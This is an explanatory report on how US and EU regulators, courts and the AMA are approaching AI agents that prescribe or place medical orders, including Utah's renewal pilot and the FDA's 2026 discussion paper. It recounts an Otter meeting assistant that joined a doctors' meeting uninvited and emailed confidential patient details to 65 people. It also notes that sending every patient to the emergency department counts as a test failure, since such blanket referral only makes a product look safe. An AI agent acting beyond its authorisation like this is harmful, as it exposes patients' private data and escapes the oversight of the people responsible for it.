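States license the people who prescribe, and the FDA regulates the products they use, but Doctronic's system is a product that does part of a prescriber's job. Public Citizen, a consumer group, quotes a *New England Journal of Medicine* article that says the chatbot "should probably be considered a device". The FDA's guidance supports this, because the system deals directly with patients and, after the pilot's first phase, decides on renewals without a professional reviewing them first.

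The Next Web (2026) reported in April that the question remained unanswered and that the state's agreement with Doctronic didn't require the FDA to be satisfied before the service expanded. The FDA could still intervene, since its inaction isn't a ruling that the system falls outside its authority.

Regulation is inconsistent for now. Under the guidance, a sepsis alert that only advises a doctor is subject to device requirements, while a system designed to renew prescriptions without prior review is operating under a state waiver. A wrong renewal may be less urgent than a missed case of sepsis, but a doctor can ignore a bad alert, while the renewal system is designed to act without that check.

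Congress may eventually decide who can authorise AI prescribing. *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, by the law firm Quarles, describes a federal bill that would let AI prescribe a drug only if state law also authorised it to do so. The firm warns that until the division of authority is clear, national pharmacies take a legal risk when they rely on prescriptions authorised under one state's rules.

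### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper titled *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (FDA, 2026). The agency stresses that the paper isn't guidance and doesn't propose a change in policy. The paper also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. According to a summary by Covington (2026), the FDA thinks some AI agents may fall outside device regulation while others could be devices, depending on what they do.

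Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA suggests rating each software function on two scales. The first is how independently the function acts, from giving general information, to telling someone what to do, to acting under supervision, to acting alone. The second is how much harm a wrong output could do. Among functions that act alone, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would rank below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Functions that only give advice can also rank high, for example if they advise whether chest pain needs emergency care.

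The first scale resembles Liu and Liu's levels of authority. The second would rate potassium tablets and a potassium infusion differently, even if an agent had the same authority over both. The strep example also suggests that the FDA thinks its device rules could cover autonomous prescribing, although the example isn't a decision about Utah.

The FDA would test the finished product as patients or clinicians use it, including its tools and instructions, because a model's score alone is weak evidence of how the agent built on it will perform. The proposed tests cover whether agents plan within safe limits, recognise tool errors and stop for a person before an irreversible action. Other tests cover repeated runs, drug doses for patients with poor kidney function, and escalation. Sending every patient to the emergency department would count as a failure, which should discourage developers from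 making a product look safe that way.

These tests match many of the failures that researchers have found in agents, but lawyers have questioned the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. The paper attracted more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The FDA's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include AI guidance, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

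Sources disagree on whether the FDA has authorised a generative AI device. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses the technology in a regulated way. Innolitics points to UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model for conversation but follows a fixed protocol underneath, so the disagreement may be about whether such a hybrid counts as a generative AI device. Either way, the clearance isn't a precedent for a language model that chooses treatment by itself.

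### When an approved product changes

Device regulators traditionally assess a particular version of a product, but an agent can change after that assessment. Its developer can rewrite its instructions or add a tool, the hospital can widen its permissions, and the model supplier can replace the underlying model.

Suppose the FDA clears an agent that reads potassium results and messages doctors, and a hospital later gives it a tool for placing orders. The model may be identical to the one the FDA assessed, but its mistakes can now reach patients. The original tests also would not show whether it creates duplicate orders after a timeout.

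US law allows a manufacturer to get some changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes, how it will test them and how they might affect safety. It can then make those changes without a new application for each one. For the potassium agent, a plan might permit a new model version only if it does at least as well as the old one on a fixed set of cases, including patients with failing kidneys.

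Such plans suit changes that a developer can foresee and test. They are less useful when a supplier alters a model without explaining how, and they aren't meant to cover a new intended use, such as turning an agent that drafts orders into one that places them.

The FDA asks in its discussion paper how to handle changes that start with the supplier. One idea is a voluntary, confidential file in which the supplier describes the model's training and known failures and commits to giving notice of updates. But the FDA acknowledges that suppliers have little incentive to disclose this information. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate contracts that fix the model version and require notice of changes.

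Monitoring after release could catch some of the remaining problems. The FDA suggests repeating the original tests, having independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watching for changes in performance. Innolitics has proposed nightly tests to detect an unannounced model change. A hospital could include the fictional potassium patient in these tests and check each morning that the agent still refers the case to a doctor. The test would have to run through the hospital's own connections, or it could miss a local fault such as a changed drug code.

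The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before release examines only one version and can bankrupt a small company. The argument has merit, but the firm sells regulatory and engineering services to the companies that would benefit. Under this approach, patients may suffer harm while the manufacturer gathers the missing evidence.

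### The European Union

The EU has no equivalent exemption for advice that a clinician can review. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is generally at least class IIa, the second lowest of four risk classes, and higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. From class IIa upwards, an independent body must assess the product before sale. A drug-interaction alert that is exempt in the US could therefore need outside assessment in Europe.

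The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI in medical devices that need third-party assessment. Developers must design the system so that people can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every action, so an agent that places orders could comply if the oversight matches its risks. The supervisor would need to be able to see what the agent is doing and stop it.

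Under the original timetable, these duties were to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until August 2, 2028, at the latest. On either timetable, they don't apply to such devices as of December 2026, although the Medical Device Regulation does.

### Who is responsible for a wrong dose?

Suppose an agent orders 30 mmol of potassium for the fictional patient, a nurse gives both that dose and the colleague's, and the patient's heart goes into a dangerous rhythm. The same injury could have quite different causes:

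| Party | Possible failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Approved the order although the kidney results were on the screen | What the screen displayed and how long the doctor looked at it |
| Hospital | Let the agent order without review, or connected it to the wrong data | Permission settings and local test records |
| Developer | Built a search tool that missed liquid potassium | Design documents and earlier error reports |
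| Model supplier | Changed the model, which then stopped checking kidney function | Model versions and test results before and after the change |

Negligence generally depends on whether a clinician or hospital took reasonable care, and product liability depends on whether a product was defective. The rules vary between countries and US states, and applying them to agents involves some guesswork. More than one party may be responsible for an error, for example if a supplier's update caused it, the developer failed to test the update, and the hospital ignored earlier warnings.

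A clinician's responsibility should depend on what they could see and control. A doctor who approved the order with the kidney results on the screen had a fair chance to stop it, unlike one who never saw the order. Even in the second case, whoever agreed to supervise the agent may still be responsible for supervising it badly. Utah has promised not to discipline doctors named on the AI's renewals, but that promise doesn't by itself protect them from a patient's lawsuit.

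Putting all the responsibility on the clinician might not make care safer. In Liu and Wu's experiment, telling doctors that they were fully responsible made no measurable difference to their accuracy. Making clinicians solely responsible would also give the developer and hospital less reason to fix faults that only they can fix.

The model supplier is the hardest party to hold responsible because it may never have tested or sold the model for medical use. In Europe, a new Product Liability Directive makes this somewhat easier because it explicitly treats software as a product and can make the maker of a defective component liable as well as the maker of the finished product. It covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured patient would still need evidence of what happened, so a hospital should keep the agent's full log and note which model version it used.

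### The American Medical Association's framework

The October 2026 framework from the American Medical Association (AMA) requires evidence before an agent gets clinical authority and requires the agent to keep performing well afterward, according to *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026). The framework sets out four questions about which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for its actions. Bruce reports that the AMA also intends these questions to guide its approach to liability and licensing.

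The requirement for continued performance is the most useful part. It implies that an agent can lose authority if a model update or a change in the patients it handles makes it less reliable. A doctor's licence is only a partial model for this, because a supplier's software update can change an agent overnight.

On October 29, the AMA followed with a separate framework on how different parties should share responsibility for AI's decisions, actions and failures (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). In its announcement, the AMA called for clear accountability to protect patients and support responsible innovation. Neither framework is law. The AMA represents physicians, who have a professional interest in who may do their work, but its call for evidence is still reasonable.

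### Agents without hospital approval

These rules and frameworks help only if a hospital knows which agents it has. Bettelheim (2026), in *Health care's emerging risk*, reports a survey of 250 security and AI officials. In it, 72% of health industry leaders said people were deploying AI tools or agents without formal approval from IT departments. Some 28% of organisations were already using agents in routine operations, and another 44% were testing them.

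The 72% is the share of leaders who reported the problem, not the share of agents that lack approval, and it covers simpler AI tools as well as agents. Imprivata, which commissioned the survey, sells security products and benefits from concern about the issue. The figure is weak evidence of how many unapproved agents can change patient records, but it suggests that hospitals can't assume there are none.

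A 2024 incident in Ontario shows how easily such software can get into a hospital meeting. A meeting assistant from the company Otter joined a doctors' meeting through a recurring calendar invitation, transcribed discussions of seven patients, and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. The assistant had no role in treatment, but it sent out confidential information without anyone at the meeting deciding that it should.

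An unapproved agent with access to medical records could do more damage. If it worked through a doctor's account, its orders might appear under the doctor's name, and an investigator might not realise that software had placed them. Nobody would have tested the agent's links to the hospital's data or written rules to block its mistakes.

Sean Kelly, Imprivata's chief medical officer, suggests giving agents credentials that work only for a particular task and a limited time. Each agent should also have its own identity, so that its actions can be told apart from a clinician's in the log. A ban on unapproved agents may not be enough if staff are using them because approved systems are slow or the workload is too heavy. A quick approval process for low-risk tools would give staff less reason to get around the rules.

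### Lighter or stricter rules

The case for lighter rules rests mainly on access. Utah officials say AI prescription renewals can reduce costs, prevent gaps in treatment and relieve overstretched doctors, especially in rural areas (Fortune, 2026). Slow regulation can also harm patients. If someone runs out of blood pressure medicine and has a stroke that an automatic renewal would have prevented, the stroke won't appear in any AI incident report.

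Business groups add that uncertainty discourages investment. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that poorly designed rules could delay useful products or drive innovation abroad. There is also a practical objection to treating agents as ordinary devices. Penn LDI, a health policy institute, argues that the FDA's system suits products with a limited set of tasks, while one generative model can interpret tests, choose doses and counsel patients.

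Supporters of stricter rules reply that a doctor does more than choose an answer. John Whyte of the AMA told Fortune that medicine also involves "judgment, context, and accountability". Patients are poorly placed to notice a dangerous recommendation. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering tighter controls on products patients use directly. A fault in widely used software can also affect thousands of people before anyone notices a pattern.

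Staff shortages support arguments both for and against lighter rules. Rural hospitals may need agents most, but Bettelheim notes that their tight budgets and overworked staff could make them especially vulnerable. A hospital with too few clinicians to do the work may also have too few to check an agent's work. Lighter rules would be safer there if someone else, such as the developer or a state programme, paid for independent testing and monitoring.

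The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports rating products by how independently they act and how much harm an error could do, and the AMA also wants oversight based on risk. It is harder to decide how much evidence a developer must produce before release. For an agent that orders repeat blood tests, a small trial followed by close monitoring may be enough. Developers should have to provide much stronger evidence before releasing an agent that starts potassium infusions, because monitoring would reveal a dangerous fault only after it had reached a patient.
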